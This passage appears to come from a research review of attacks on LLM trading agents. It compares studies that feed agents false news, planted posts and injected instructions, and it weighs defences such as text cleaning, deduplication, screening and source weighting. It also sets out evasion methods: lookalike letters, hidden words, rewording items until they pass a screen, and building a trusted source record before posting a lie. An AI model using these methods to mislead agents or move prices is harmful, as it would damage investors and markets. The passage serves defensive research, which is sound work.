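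In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) replaced the news and social posts about selected stocks with coordinated false stories about events such as crises and technical breakthroughs, but left prices unchanged. The agents could trade about 100 Nasdaq stocks with $5,000 in a replay of market data from 1 to 31 October.

One agent, which could choose its own tools and the order of its steps, returned 7.81% without news, 11.59% with genuine news and 5.26% with false news. It also took large risks, holding nearly 80% of its portfolio in a single stock at one point in each run with news.

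A month is too short to attribute the whole 6.3-point difference to the false news. In such a concentrated portfolio, one lucky pick can account for several points. An annualized Sharpe ratio estimated from one month also has a standard error of about 3.5, much larger than the 1.14 gap between the two runs' ratios (4.34 and 3.20). Yan and colleagues left out trading costs, which would have affected the more active runs most.

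The second agent, which followed a fixed sequence of steps, earned 5.83% when given the false news. Yan and colleagues call this close to its normal result and credit the fixed sequence with limiting the damage. But in their other tests, the same type of agent earned only about 1% without an attack, so these figures are not evidence that false news lowered its return.

A stable return does not prove that an agent resisted false information, because the agent may be ignoring genuine news as well as false news. *TraderBench* (Yuan, Xu and colleagues) exposed 12 models to simulated manipulation of cryptocurrency markets. Seven scored almost the same in every condition because they followed a fixed strategy whatever the market did.

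### Why the success rates cannot be compared

A higher attack success rate does not always mean that an agent is more vulnerable, because researchers define success differently. Suppose an attacker wants an agent to sell, and the agent makes one decision a day for 100 days. Without false news, it would buy on 50 days, hold on 30 and sell on 20. The false news changes 20 purchases to holds, 10 purchases to sales and 5 holds to sales. If any change counts as a success, the rate is 35%. If only changes to selling count, and the 20 days when the agent would have sold anyway are excluded, the rate is 15 out of 80, or 19%.

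Na, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, used the stricter definition. They tested a team of GPT-4.1 agents on four large technology and car stocks and Bitcoin over 61 trading days in early 2026. They replaced the text of 10% of the news articles with false stories that favoured either buying or selling. The agent team switched to selling on 21.8% of the days when it could have, and to buying on 19.1%.

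| Study | What the attacker does | Test | What the researchers measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Saxena | Adds one false post | One-call agent, 15 stocks, one day | Any change in action or number of shares | 62% |
| Liu and colleagues | Adds edited news daily and changes the agent's instructions | Agent with memory, Bitcoin, 60 days | Any change in action | 26.67% |
| Na and colleagues | Falsifies 10% of articles | Team of agents, four stocks and Bitcoin, 61 days | Change to the attacker's chosen action | 21.8% (sell), 19.1% (buy) |
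| Rizvani and colleagues | Alters one stock's headlines on one day | Sentiment model and price forecast, ten stocks, 14 months | Effect on total return | Average loss of 3.2 to 3.7 points, worst 17.7 |
| Yan and colleagues | Replaces news and posts about selected stocks | Agent that chooses its own steps, about 100 stocks, one month | Total return | 11.59% with genuine news, 5.26% with false news |

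The definition of success explains only part of the gap between 62% and about 20%. In Wang and Saxena's tests of specific events, the false item changed the agent's decision in 543 of 990 runs (55%). The agent took exactly the action the false item favoured in 474 runs (48%). In most of the other 69, it cancelled a planned purchase after false bad news. The rest of the gap must come from other differences, such as the false items themselves, the amount of genuine news around them, the model and the use of a team.

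False news also does not always change more decisions than false instructions do. When Na and colleagues added instructions to 10% of social posts, the instructions shifted 29.8% of decisions towards selling and 24.0% towards buying. These rates were slightly higher than those for false articles, though the differences were not statistically significant.

A high success rate also does not imply a large loss. Na and colleagues calculated how much each changed decision would have altered the final value of a $100,000 account. False articles raised that value by an average of $4 per attempt, and the typical successful attack did not change it. For example, an order to sell has no effect if the account holds no shares. These figures exclude trading costs and isolate one day's decision, so they are of little use for estimating the cost of a sustained attack.

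### Do the experiments exaggerate the danger?

An agent may change its trade after receiving a false item for reasons unrelated to the false claim. Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, and adding any text, true or false, can affect the answer.

In Lu and Zhang's study of forecasting programs, five false articles that pointed to "yes" pushed 74% of the eligible forecasts from below 50% to above it. Five balanced articles on the same topics did this to 30%, and rerunning the program moved 12% of forecasts across the 50% line. The false content therefore accounted for about 44 of the 74 percentage points, and an experiment without a comparison text would have considerably overstated its effect.

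Wang and Saxena ran their agent 150 times without a false item and its decision never changed, which ruled out random variation. They did not use neutral news as a comparison, but some of their other tests serve a similar purpose. Items about the wrong company changed 7% of decisions, and the arrest report without its named source changed none. Extra text alone therefore probably explains little of the 62%. It could explain more of Liu and colleagues' 26.67%, which counts every difference from a run without false news.

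The experiments also place false items directly in the agent's reading. In practice,

share of posts that change a trade = share that reach the agent × share of those that change its decision.

If an agent's collector picks up one in ten false posts, a 62% success rate among the collected posts becomes 6.2% of all false posts. Nobody has measured what share of false posts the collectors pick up for the brokers' customers, who choose many different feeds.

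There is some evidence that false text can reach an agent. Lu and Zhang added false articles to a collection of 17.4 million real ones, and the search program still retrieved 84% of them. Because they added the articles themselves, they did not test whether a web crawler would have found them. Rizvani and colleagues checked four common programs for collecting web pages. Three left hidden words in the text, and none corrected lookalike letters. Of the 27 finance professionals they also surveyed, 16 said that data vendors prepare the news their industry uses. Planting an item in a vendor's feed is harder than posting one online.

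In their main experiment, Wang and Saxena usually placed the false item under a label that marked it as adversarial, which in one respect made the attack harder than it would be in practice. When they tested 12 effective items without the label and at the top of the feed, the rate for GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%.

The small size of the models is a further concern. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, FinBERT is much smaller, and Lu and Zhang used models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Wang and Saxena consider cheap, fast models a realistic choice for ordinary investors, but the 62% may not apply to customers who connect a leading model to a brokerage account. Stronger models resist some kinds of false item, although GPT-5 still changed its decision in 45% of a smaller set of tests.

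Finally, real feeds contain other news, some of which may contradict a false report. Wang and Saxena surrounded a false item with up to 240 other headlines, and the false item still changed every decision on the three stocks they tried. However, they drew these headlines from a pool of only 12 about the wider economy, so none concerned the company or cast doubt on the claim. Na and colleagues kept 90% of the genuine articles, which may help explain their lower rates. When they raised the false share to 40% and then 80%, their success rate in making the agents buy rose from 19.1% to 28.4% and then 30.6%.

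The agents in these experiments had no denial to read, even when they had genuine articles about the company. In the 2025 tariff-pause case, the White House's denial came 22 minutes after the first known post, so an agent that traded in between would have been in a similar position. An agent that trades once a day would often see both the false report and the denial. Wang and Saxena call genuine reporting that contradicts the claim the stronger test, and leave it to future work.

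## Do stronger models or teams of agents resist false items better?

The 62% attack success rate comes from GPT-4o-mini, a small model that made each decision alone in one call. Using a stronger model or dividing the work among several agents usually lowered the success rate in tests, but the size of the drop varied with the model, the kind of false item and the way the team combined its reports.

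### Larger models on the same five items

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena replayed five false items on two larger OpenAI models. They ran each item three times on each model for each of five stocks.

| False item | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single false fact (two items) | 100% | 93% | 43% |
| A claimed change of mood | 53% | 33% | 40% |
| Invented technical indicators | 20% | 0% | 60% |
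| Several invented sources that agree | 53% | 0% | 40% |
| **All five items** | **65%** | **44%** | **45%** |

Wang and Saxena attribute GPT-4o's results to what the model can check. The agent's prompt contains the stock's real indicators, so if a false item gives an indicator as 18 and the prompt gives it as 55, a capable model can compare the two and reject the item. But nothing in the prompt shows whether the police have arrested a chief executive. A true report of an arrest would look the same as a false one, so the agent can't tell them apart by reading more carefully and would need information from outside its prompt.

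GPT-5 doesn't fit this explanation well. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem before it answers, yet invented indicators changed 60% of its decisions. It resisted false facts better than GPT-4o did, but only on Apple and Microsoft, where it had no position and never changed its decision. On the three stocks it had chosen to own, false facts changed about 72% of its decisions. Its inaction on Apple doesn't prove that it disbelieved the false facts, since it had no shares to sell.

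With 25 combinations of item and stock per model, each average has a chance error of about 10 points. The test is therefore too small to rank GPT-4o and GPT-5, and the figures for individual kinds of item are even less reliable.

### How a label can make a model look immune

GPT-4o-mini changed its decision more often when false items had no adversarial marker and appeared at the top of the feed. Wang and Saxena ran the same test on three other models, using the same 12 items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed none of its decisions when the items carried the marker and 46% when they looked like ordinary headlines. GPT-4.1 mini changed 70% in both cases, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's rate rose only from 67% to 72%.

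The item's position changed along with the marker, so we can't tell from this test which mattered more. Either way, Claude would have looked immune on a benchmark that marks its attacks, even though a real attacker would never add the marker. The GPT-5 test also used marked items, so its 45% may be too low. Wang and Saxena also chose the 12 items because they worked well against GPT-4o-mini, so items written specifically for Claude might do better than 46%.

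### Newer models and real hoaxes

None of these models was among the strongest available in late 2026. Wang and Saxena tested three newer models in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026), GPT-5.6 Luna, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, though these are also built for speed and low cost. Each model managed 300 shares of one stock and saw its recent prices. In half the cases, it also saw an unsourced headline claiming the SEC was investigating the company's accounts. Wang and Saxena then replaced that headline with hoaxes that had moved real markets, each attributed to its original source.

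| False report | GPT-5.6 Luna sold | DeepSeek sold | Gemini sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsourced SEC investigation | 77% | 100% | 100% |
| Emulex press release, 2000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Associated Press tweet, 2013 | under 4% | 99% | 96% |
| Explosion at the Pentagon, 2023 | under 4% | 99% | 90% |
| Tweet from a fake Eli Lilly account, 2022 | 0% | 25% | 97% |

When the models sold, they sold all or nearly all of the shares. The GPT-4o-mini experiments left open whether false news would cause such a sale, because that agent already planned to sell any stock it owned. Wang and Saxena also tried a prompt in which simulated analysts summarised the data and a risk manager urged caution. Luna still sold in at least 20 of 27 cases for each false headline.

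Luna treated the two explosion reports differently from the other items. In 307 of its 324 replies to them, it held and wrote that the item needed confirmation. But it usually sold on the SEC headline, which named no source. Its response evidently depends on the kind of story, so an attacker can choose a kind that it is more likely to trade on.

Tests built on famous hoaxes can make a model look more careful than it would be with a new hoax, because it may remember the famous one. Gemini sold in 96% of cases when the Associated Press tweet said "the President", but in only 28% when it gave the original name, Barack Obama. In most of its other replies to that version, Gemini named the 2013 hack or called the item a hoax.

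These rates apply to alarming claims given to a model with no other news. Ordinary bad headlines had no such effect in Wang's portfolio tests, which also used GPT-5.6 Luna.

Since Luna asked for confirmation, an obvious next experiment is to test whether a trading agent resists false items better when it can search for confirmation itself. No such test appears to have been published. The nearest evidence comes from Lu and Zhang's forecasting programs, which searched a news collection and usually retrieved the planted articles along with the real ones. A search would help only if the attacker had not planted several copies. More reasoning without new information may help little. Yuan and colleagues found that extended thinking raised models' scores on finding information by 26 points but their scores on cryptocurrency trading by only 0.3.

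### Teams with an aggregator and teams that debate

In *Fake News, Real Crashes*, Wang and Saxena also compared their single agent with three kinds of team. All of them ended with the same trader, so only the steps before it differed:

- **Chain:** a news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to the trader.
- **Aggregator:** three analysts (fundamentals, price charts and sentiment) report separately to an aggregator, who writes a summary for the trader.
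- **Debate:** three analysts exchange views over two rounds, and the trader reads the whole discussion.

| False item | One agent | Chain | Aggregator | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single false fact | 100% | 12% | 12% | 100% |
| A claimed change of mood | 38% | 3% | 0% | 20% |
| A one-sided selection of evidence | 62% | 47% | 20% | 88% |
| Invented technical indicators | 88% | 28% | 3% | 78% |
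| Several invented sources that agree | 88% | 53% | 10% | 88% |
| **Average** | **75%** | **28%** | **9%** | **74%** |

The false claim reached at least one agent's report in every run, including those where the attack failed. Wang and Saxena therefore attribute the protection to the last step, where an aggregator compares the claim with the other assessments and the real indicators. The trader then receives a qualified summary that gives it less reason to act. In a debate, by contrast, the analysts repeat the claim to one another, and the trader sees three analysts who agree, although all three took their opinion from one false item.

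A team that seldom trades would also score well, so Wang and Saxena rescored each team against the decisions it made without false news. The averages barely changed for the aggregator (10%) and the chain (31%) but rose to 84% for debate. This check is weak because, without false news, the single agent and the aggregator team each traded only one of the eight stocks.

The experiment also contained no genuine alarming headline. A summary that plays down a false arrest would probably play down a real one too, and a team that ignores both loses part of the benefit of reading the news. The sample is small, with eight stocks and one text for each kind of false item. The gap between 75% and 9% is too wide to be due to chance, but other texts could easily reverse the ranking of the chain and the aggregator.

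### Do other experiments agree?

Na and colleagues compared four ways of combining reports from three analysts, who covered prices, news and social posts. They ran the teams on GPT-4.1 and on Qwen3-235B, a large open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. When 10% of the news articles were false, these shares of decisions switched to the attacker's choice:

| How the team decides | GPT-4.1, to sell | GPT-4.1, to buy | Qwen, to sell | Qwen, to buy |
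|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the analysts | 0.7% | 44.2% | 4.1% | 43.4% |
| Analysts revise after reading each other, then one agent decides | 1.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 85.4% |
| Chain | 5.2% | 41.6% | 23.2% | 77.6% |
| One agent reads all reports and decides | 5.6% | 23.6% | 16.7% | 66.7% |

Majority voting almost always stopped false reasons to sell but often let through false reasons to buy. With three analysts, two votes decide, so a misled news analyst needs only one of the other two to favour the attacker's choice already. On about 45% of the relevant days, at least one of the other GPT-4.1 analysts was voting to buy anyway. When Na and colleagues attacked two of the three analysts, the attack's success rate rose to 69%.

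In both experiments, a single agent was more vulnerable than most teams. Averaged over three attacks aimed at buying, the rate for GPT-4.1 was 70% for one agent and 29% to 48% for the teams. The difference was smaller for Qwen, at 88% for one agent and 60% to 82% for the teams. One of these attacks rewrote an analyst's instructions, which someone who can only post news couldn't do. Both experiments also roughly support the conclusion that one agent reading every report resists false articles at least as well as a chain of agents.

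Results differ on whether agents should discuss their reports. When agents revised their reports after reading those of other agents, GPT-4.1 was at its best in resisting false reasons to buy, but Qwen was at its worst. Discussion can correct an error or spread it, and so far the choice of model seems to matter as much as the structure of the team.

Fewer changed decisions also did not mean smaller losses. Without an attack, the voting team on GPT-4.1 beat a buy-and-hold investor by 12.3 percentage points over three months. False reasons to buy cut that lead to 0.3 points, while the lead of the team with one deciding agent fell from 5.4 points to 1.4. These are averages over only four stocks and Bitcoin.

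Any of these structures fails if the attacker reaches the agent that makes the final decision. Na and colleagues changed more than 95% of decisions by adding text to the risk manager's input that claimed authority to suspend its controls, an attack that requires access inside the system. *Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, an analysis presented at the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, also reports weaknesses in all four roles of a trading team, based on six technology stocks. Its roles and attacks are so similar to those of Na and colleagues that the two may not be independent evidence.

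### Planted posts and extra coordinators

Sua, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Contagion on the Trading Floor*, tested planted social posts. Their agents traded Apple shares in November 2021, while an attacker supplied between 15% and 75% of the posts they read, all strongly negative. The table shows how much the posts changed the one-month return, in percentage points:

| Arrangement | GPT-4o-mini | Qwen2.5-7B |
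|---|---|---|
| One agent | −5.2 to −6.2 | −4.5 to −5.2 |
| Three analysts, one coordinator | −0.6 to −4.4 | −1.5 to −6.1 |
| Three analysts, two coordinators | −0.3 to −2.4 | −1.5 to −2.1 |
| One coordinator for good news, one for bad | −0.1 to −1.3 | +0.4 to −0.9 |
| Three coordinators, each comparing two sources | +0.1 to −1.1 | +0.2 to −0.8 |

In the team with one coordinator, the posts shifted the coordinator's forecast about half as far as the social analyst's, because the news and fundamentals analysts still had clean information. Adding more coordinators reduced the damage further. Posts that were randomly positive or negative did no harm, so the attacker's posts need to be consistently positive or consistently negative.

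Sua and colleagues conclude that the single agent was the most fragile on both models. Their figures support this less clearly for Qwen, where the ordinary team lost at least as much as the single agent once 45% of the posts were planted. The evidence is also narrow, covering one stock in one month. Apple's price rose that November, so pessimism hurt returns, but the same posts might have helped in a falling month.

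### Would many agents trade alike?

One misled account barely moves a price, so the larger worry is that thousands of agents read the same feeds through a few models and would all react together. When people disagree about a report, some buy while others sell, which steadies the price. Wang and Saxena argue that agents remove much of this disagreement because their models have learned to trust the same signs of credibility. The survey *Agentic Trading* (2026) makes a similar argument and calls the risk plausible.

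Experiments support the first step, that different models often respond to the same item in similar ways. The 12 false items placed as ordinary headlines changed between 46% and 72% of decisions for four models from three companies. Three newer models all sold after the Emulex release.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, measured the similarity more generally. They gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades that responded to the gap between a share's price and its true value. The rest of the trades were still correlated between models. If ρ is the average correlation, σ² the variance of one model's remaining trades and N the number of models, the variance of their average is

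(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ².

Only the first term shrinks as N grows. Ross and colleagues estimate σ² at 0.021 and the second term at 0.010, which implies a correlation of almost 0.5. Averaging ten such models gives a variance of 0.011, compared with 0.002 if they were independent. Using many models therefore removes only about half the variance.

More capable models were more alike, and having the same maker made no significant difference, so switching between leading companies' models may give an investor little diversity. But the 21 pairs all come from the same seven models, so the trend is less certain than its statistics suggest. The remaining trades also include reactions to price trends and analysts' views, which sensible traders might share.

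### From similar decisions to falling prices

Nobody has measured what LLM trading agents do to real prices. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that agents with accurate information moved the price closer to the true value, and that agreement among the agents helped. When every agent read commentary claiming that the true value was 25% to 30% below the displayed value, the pricing error grew to five to seven times that of a market of random traders. The commentary also told agents to trade on the lower value, so the result reflects the combined effect of false information and instructions.

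Wang and Saxena simulated a crash using the decisions they measured in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* Each agent held 300 shares and made a decision every four minutes. After the false SEC headline, the price fell by at least 5% in 2% of runs with 100 DeepSeek agents, 92% of runs with 200 and all runs with 300.

Those numbers depend heavily on the set-up. The simulated market was about as deep as that of a thinly traded stock, and each agent sold everything in one order. When agents split their sales into four orders, 200 agents never caused a crash, although 400 still did. When each agent worked to its own timetable of one to ten minutes, 400 agents caused a crash in only 13% of runs, but 600 did in 97%. In a market five times as deep, it took about 1,500 agents to cause a crash. That is 1% of the agent accounts Robinhood reported, but those agents would all have to own the same stock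 and follow the same model's decisions.

Other evidence points to more variety in how agents trade. *Machine Spirits* (2026) found a wide range of trading behaviour among 15 models in simulated markets, though mixing them did not guarantee stable prices. According to Ren and colleagues, language-model agents in Federal Reserve experiments herded less than people and relied mostly on their own information. A false item is still dangerous, because agents that ignore one another can still sell together if they all rely on the same headline.

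In June 2026 Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, warned that agents reacting in unison could amplify volatility and might require new regulation (Constantin, 2026, *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns*). By early July the Bank was exploring ways to shut off trading in an emergency (Computer Weekly, 2026, *Bank of England explores trading ‘kill switches’ to contain AI meltdowns*). In November Jonathan Hall, a member of its Financial Policy Committee, said that agents might collude and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*). The committee's assessment that month examined agents at different institutions responding to similar information (Business Quarter, 2026, *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI*).

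These are warnings about what could happen. Economists have a standard measure of herding, which tests whether investors buy or sell the same shares together more often than they would by chance. Ren and colleagues found no study that applies this measure to live agent trading or records how agents at different firms act together in a real market.

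## How can items be checked and sources weighted?

A language model cannot tell from a headline alone whether the news is true, so developers check items before a model trades on them. A pipeline usually cleans the text first, then matches it to a company, removes duplicates, screens out unsuitable items and weights the rest. Researchers have built all of these steps and tested some against attacks. Checking who issued an item and whether independent sources agree could work better against well-written false reports, but these checks are still mostly proposals.

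### Cleaning the text

Cleaning is meant to undo edits that human readers would not see, such as lookalike letters and hidden words. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that replaces Cyrillic letters with the Latin letters they resemble before the system matches a headline to a company. It stopped every lookalike attack in their tests and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. Standard Unicode normalisation would not have been enough, because it treats a Cyrillic "А" as a different letter from a Latin one.

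The program corrects only the substitutions on its list, so an attacker could evade it by writing "Goog|e", with a vertical bar in place of the "l". A rule that turned every bar into an "l" would damage genuine headlines that use bars as separators.

A scraper can drop hidden text that a page marks as invisible, but the same method keeps words set in type of size zero and would also keep white words on an almost white background. Rizvani and colleagues advise news vendors to store both the raw page and a screenshot, so that investigators can compare them later. Software could also read the text from the screenshot, but Rizvani and colleagues cite evidence that this is unreliable.

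### Matching items to the right company

A strict matching rule avoids confusion but loses information. Kirtac kept only articles about a single company, which discarded more than a third of the collection. Feng and colleagues accepted items tagged with up to three companies, then had a model judge whether each item was about the relevant company. Neither rule would connect the Larkfield recall to a brake supplier that the article doesn't name.

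Matching also affects security. In Wang and Saxena's tests, the two false reports that changed every decision referred only to "this company". The agent applied them to whichever stock it was considering, because the researchers had placed them in that stock's news. A pipeline that rejects posts naming no company would block this version of the attack but add little protection, since the same reports worked just as often with the ticker added.

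### Removing duplicates

Kargarzadeh, Khaledian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Model-Driven Small-Capitalization Trading* that scoring every article separately lets syndicated copies give one event too much weight. Suppose four outlets carry the Larkfield recall, which scores −0.6, and one carries news of a large order, which scores +0.6. An agent that averages all five articles gets −0.36, while one that counts each event once gets zero.

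Copies also look like confirmation. If all four outlets reprinted Larkfield's release, an agent that counts outlets will treat one source as four.

Developers differ widely in what they treat as a duplicate. The table includes a system that scores headlines for a public market gauge, described in *Hybrid News Sentiment Engine* (Aigner, 2026).

| System | What it compares | Similarity needed | Time window | What it keeps |
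|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirtac | Articles about the same company | Cosine above 0.80 | Five trading days | The earliest article |
| Kargarzadeh and colleagues | Article summaries | Cosine of 0.90 | 30 days | The most typical article, plus a count of stories |
| Aigner | Headlines | Exact match, or 0.85 overlap of three-character sequences | Same day for exact matches, otherwise 24 hours | The first headline collected |
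| Feng and colleagues | Headlines about the same type of event | 0.30 overlap of words | One week, then a check against the past eight weeks | One story, with a measure of how many items it contains |

The thresholds aren't directly comparable because they apply to different measures. Cosine similarity compares the numerical vectors that represent two texts, and equals 1 when the vectors point in the same direction. Overlap, or Jaccard similarity, is the number of distinct words (or character sequences) that two headlines share, divided by the total number of distinct ones across both headlines.

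All of these measures compare wording, and a correction can have almost the same wording as the original. "Larkfield recalls 40,000 vans over brake fault" and the same headline with 60,000 vans share about 87% of their three-character sequences. Aigner's rule would therefore discard the corrected figure.

A denial causes a similar problem for a looser rule:

| Compared with "Larkfield recalls 40,000 vans over brake fault" | Shared words | Different words in both | Overlap |
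|---|---|---|---|
| "Brake fault prompts Larkfield to recall 40,000 vans" | 5 | 10 | 0.50 |
| "Larkfield denies recall of 40,000 vans over brake fault" | 6 | 10 | 0.60 |

The denial resembles the original more closely than an honest rewrite does. With a threshold of 0.30, both the denial and the rewrite would be grouped with the recall story, unless the model assigned the denial to a different type of event. A pipeline should therefore check for changed numbers and words such as "denies" or "corrects" before it discards or merges an item.

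The choice of which copy to keep also matters. Keeping the earliest article favours whoever publishes first, even if their report is false. Keeping the most typical article favours the most common wording, so an attacker could replace a true story by flooding the feed with altered copies of it.

Removing duplicates does not necessarily improve forecasts. When Feng and colleagues switched off the comparison with stories from earlier weeks, the rank correlation between the system's forecasts and the next week's returns changed by only 0.0005, with an interval from −0.0036 to 0.0046. When they planted the same false claim in three consecutive weeks, it still succeeded in between 11% and 42% of cases. This interval is wide because there were only 27 trials.

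### Screening for relevance, novelty and promotion

Most pipelines then remove items that are off-topic, old or written to promote a share. Feng and colleagues describe this step in unusual detail. Their system first examines each item's headline and up to six sentences of its summary. It keeps sentences that report a development and drops those that give an opinion about one. If no sentences remain, it sets the item aside.

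The model then answers 13 multiple-choice questions about each remaining item. The system keeps an item only if the model gives at least a 50% probability that it concerns the company and at least a 50% probability that it reports something new. The system also rejects an item if the model finds text that tries to control how an automated reader rates it, and cuts an item's weight to a quarter if the model finds advertising or stock promotion. Of the 74,314 item-company pairs that reached these questions, 43% passed.

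To test the guards, the researchers planted text targeting stocks that had narrowly missed selection for an equally weighted portfolio of 20. An attack succeeded if the text brought the stock into the portfolio.

| Planted text | Success without guards | Success with guards |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to AI readers | 5.6% | 0% |
| Hidden instruction | 4.4% | 0% |
| Text that labels itself good news | 8.8% | 0% |
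| Stock promotion | 4.8% | 4.0% |
| False press release | 37.4% | 31.5% |
| False fact written as a news report | 22.5% | 22.5% |

The guards stopped text that tried to influence the reader directly, but they had no effect on false facts, which contain no instructions or sales language to detect. Paid articles promoting small companies such as Galena might get past the guards for the same reason if their writers kept to a factual tone.

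An attacker can also adapt items to pass the screen. In a separate test on an open model, the researchers allowed up to 64 attempts to reword each of 30 items. They found a version of every item that passed the screen, and for 70% of the items they raised the model's judgment of the news by a full level, for example from "neutral or mixed" to "mildly helpful".

Screening every item separately also did worse than the main alternative, in which the model answered one question about all of a stock's news together. Attacks succeeded 10.5% of the time with separate screening and 0.1% of the time with the single question. The simpler method may not have been any better at detecting false news, because the code that learned how much to rely on the model's answers gave good news a positive weight in only 1% of weeks, so favourable text could rarely help a stock. When Feng and colleagues reversed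 the sign of that weight, attacks succeeded 21.9% of the time.

### Weighting a story

After the screens, the system combines everything it has kept about a stock into one news-impact score. For each story it calculates

impact = ρ × v × m × d × (1 − u/2) × (1 + (ln w)/4).

The factors are:

- **ρ, promotion:** 1 for ordinary news and 0.25 for an item that the model judges to be promotional.
- **v, novelty:** 1 minus the highest probability that the story repeats one of up to five stored stories from the past eight weeks.
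- **m, importance:** how much the development matters, in the model's judgment.
- **d, effect:** how far the development helps (positive) or harms (negative) the business.
- **u, doubt:** the probability that the event is unconfirmed.
- **w, width:** the size of the group of items that report the story.

Code limits each story's impact to between −1.5 and 1.5, adds up the stories and limits the total to between −3 and 3.

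The Larkfield recall could appear as a single report citing an unnamed source or as a confirmed story in four outlets. In this example, importance ranges from 0 to 1 and effect from −2 to 2.

| Factor | Unconfirmed, one report | Confirmed, four outlets |
|---|---|---|
| Promotion, ρ | 1 | 1 |
| Novelty, v | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Importance, m | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Effect, d | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Doubt, u, and the resulting factor | 0.9, so 0.55 | 0.05, so 0.975 |
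| Width, w, and the resulting factor | 1, so 1 | 4, so 1.35 |
| **Impact** | **−0.59** | **−1.42** |

The confirmed story counts about 2.4 times as much, which is sensible. But a report still keeps half its weight when the model assigns a 100% probability that it is unconfirmed.

The formula also has no factor for who published the story. The model estimates doubt from the text, so an attacker can lower that estimate by writing that the company has confirmed the recall. Four differently worded posts with that claim would score −1.42, the same as the genuine story. Each additional post helps the attacker less. The system reads at most 40 items per stock each week, and even if all 40 reported one story, the width factor would only reach 1.92.

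Tian, Salim and Xue (2025), in *TradingGroup*, use a simpler score to decide which search results their team of trading agents will read:

importance = 0.55 × base + 0.25 × probability + 0.20.

The base score comes from rules about keywords and length, and a small language model estimates the probability that the news will have an impact. The final score also adds 0.20 to every item, which doesn't change their order. The score doesn't depend on the source, so a false report of an arrest that rates 0.9 on both measures would score 0.92, and the agent would read it before a dry regulatory filing that rates 0.4 and 0.3 and scores about 0.50. The system also selects the top items before it removes duplicates, so several copies of a dramatic story can push other news out of the selection.

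A developer cannot rely on the language model to make up for a missing source weight. In Lu and Zhang's forecasting experiment, false articles had the same effect whether they were attributed to a newswire or an obscure website. Ordinary code has to apply the weight, for example by multiplying an item's impact by 1 for a company filing and by 0.2 for an unknown account. With a weight of 0.2, the four false posts would score −0.28 instead of −1.42.

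### Learning which sources to trust

Fixed weights depend on the developer's judgment, so it's tempting to learn them from results. Aigner's system does this for scoring methods, though not for sources. It scores headlines with a word list, a record of how the market moved after similar headlines, and optionally a language model. Every six hours it calculates the rank correlation between each method's recent scores and later moves in S&P 500 futures, and sets

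weight = max(0.05, correlation) / sum of max(0.05, correlation) over all methods.

The minimum of 0.05 keeps every method in use, but it is larger than the correlation of about 0.02 that careful tests find for news. If three methods have true correlations of −0.01, 0.02 and 0.04, the formula should give each a third of the weight. But with 200 headlines, chance typically shifts a correlation by about 0.07. A method that reaches 0.15 by luck while the other two stay below the minimum gets 60% of the weight.

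Learning source weights from returns would be harder still, because each source publishes only some of the items. An estimate for a source with 500 items has a standard error of about 0.045, more than twice the signal. A source could also score well by describing price moves that have already happened, unless the system measures returns from the time of publication.

A better record would count how often a source's claims turn out to be true. One simple rule is

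reliability = (confirmed claims + 1) / (all checked claims + 2),

which gives a new source 0.5 and moves towards its actual record as evidence builds up. But a patient attacker can exploit this rule. An account that copies 98 true headlines from a newswire reaches 99/100 = 0.99. An honest local newspaper with ten correct stories out of ten has only 11/12 = 0.92. The attacker then posts one false report, which enters the system with almost full weight. Even after the system discovers the lie, the account's reliability falls only to 99/101 = 0.98.

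Crediting a source only for claims it published first would make this attack harder, because the attacker would need genuine scoops. A heavy penalty for a serious false report would prevent a second attempt. Neither rule protects against a hijacked account, such as the Associated Press account that posted a false report in 2013, because the attacker takes over a record that somebody else built over years.

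### Why a text-only filter cannot settle the matter

Wang and Saxena explain a basic limit of filters that read each item and flag suspicious ones, which is where many developers would start. A false report that a chief executive was arrested overnight can use exactly the same words as a true one. Because the filter's output depends only on the text, it must give both reports the same answer, so it can't block the false one without also blocking the true one.

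Most false reports differ in wording from true ones, so filters can catch careless fakes. Kogan and colleagues' style-based program, for example, caught some of the paid articles but missed most of them. An attacker can also test drafts against a filter before posting them. Liu and colleagues' attack program discards drafts that a detector would probably flag. Prompt-injection filters help even less, because they look for instructions and false news doesn't contain any.

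The rarity of false items makes the problem worse. Suppose a feed of 10,000 items contains 10 false ones, and a filter catches 90% of false items but also flags 5% of genuine ones:

| | False items | Genuine items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Passed | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |
| Total | 10 | 9,990 | 10,000 |

Only 9 of the 509 flags (1.8%) are correct. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only 9 genuine items, fewer than one in a thousand.

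Blocking every flagged item could cost more than it saves. If each genuine item is worth 3 basis points to the agent, blocking the genuine items loses about 1,500 basis points in total. Blocking the false items saves 900 basis points if each would have cost 1%, roughly the size of the brief market fall in 2013. The filter breaks even when the average false item would cost about 1.7%. Preventing one trade near the bottom of the Emulex fall would be enough to justify the filter, so the result depends heavily on rare, large losses.

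A filter is more useful for deciding which items to check more closely. In this example, a flagged item is about 18 times as likely to be false as an average item, and the agent would need to check only 509 items instead of 10,000.

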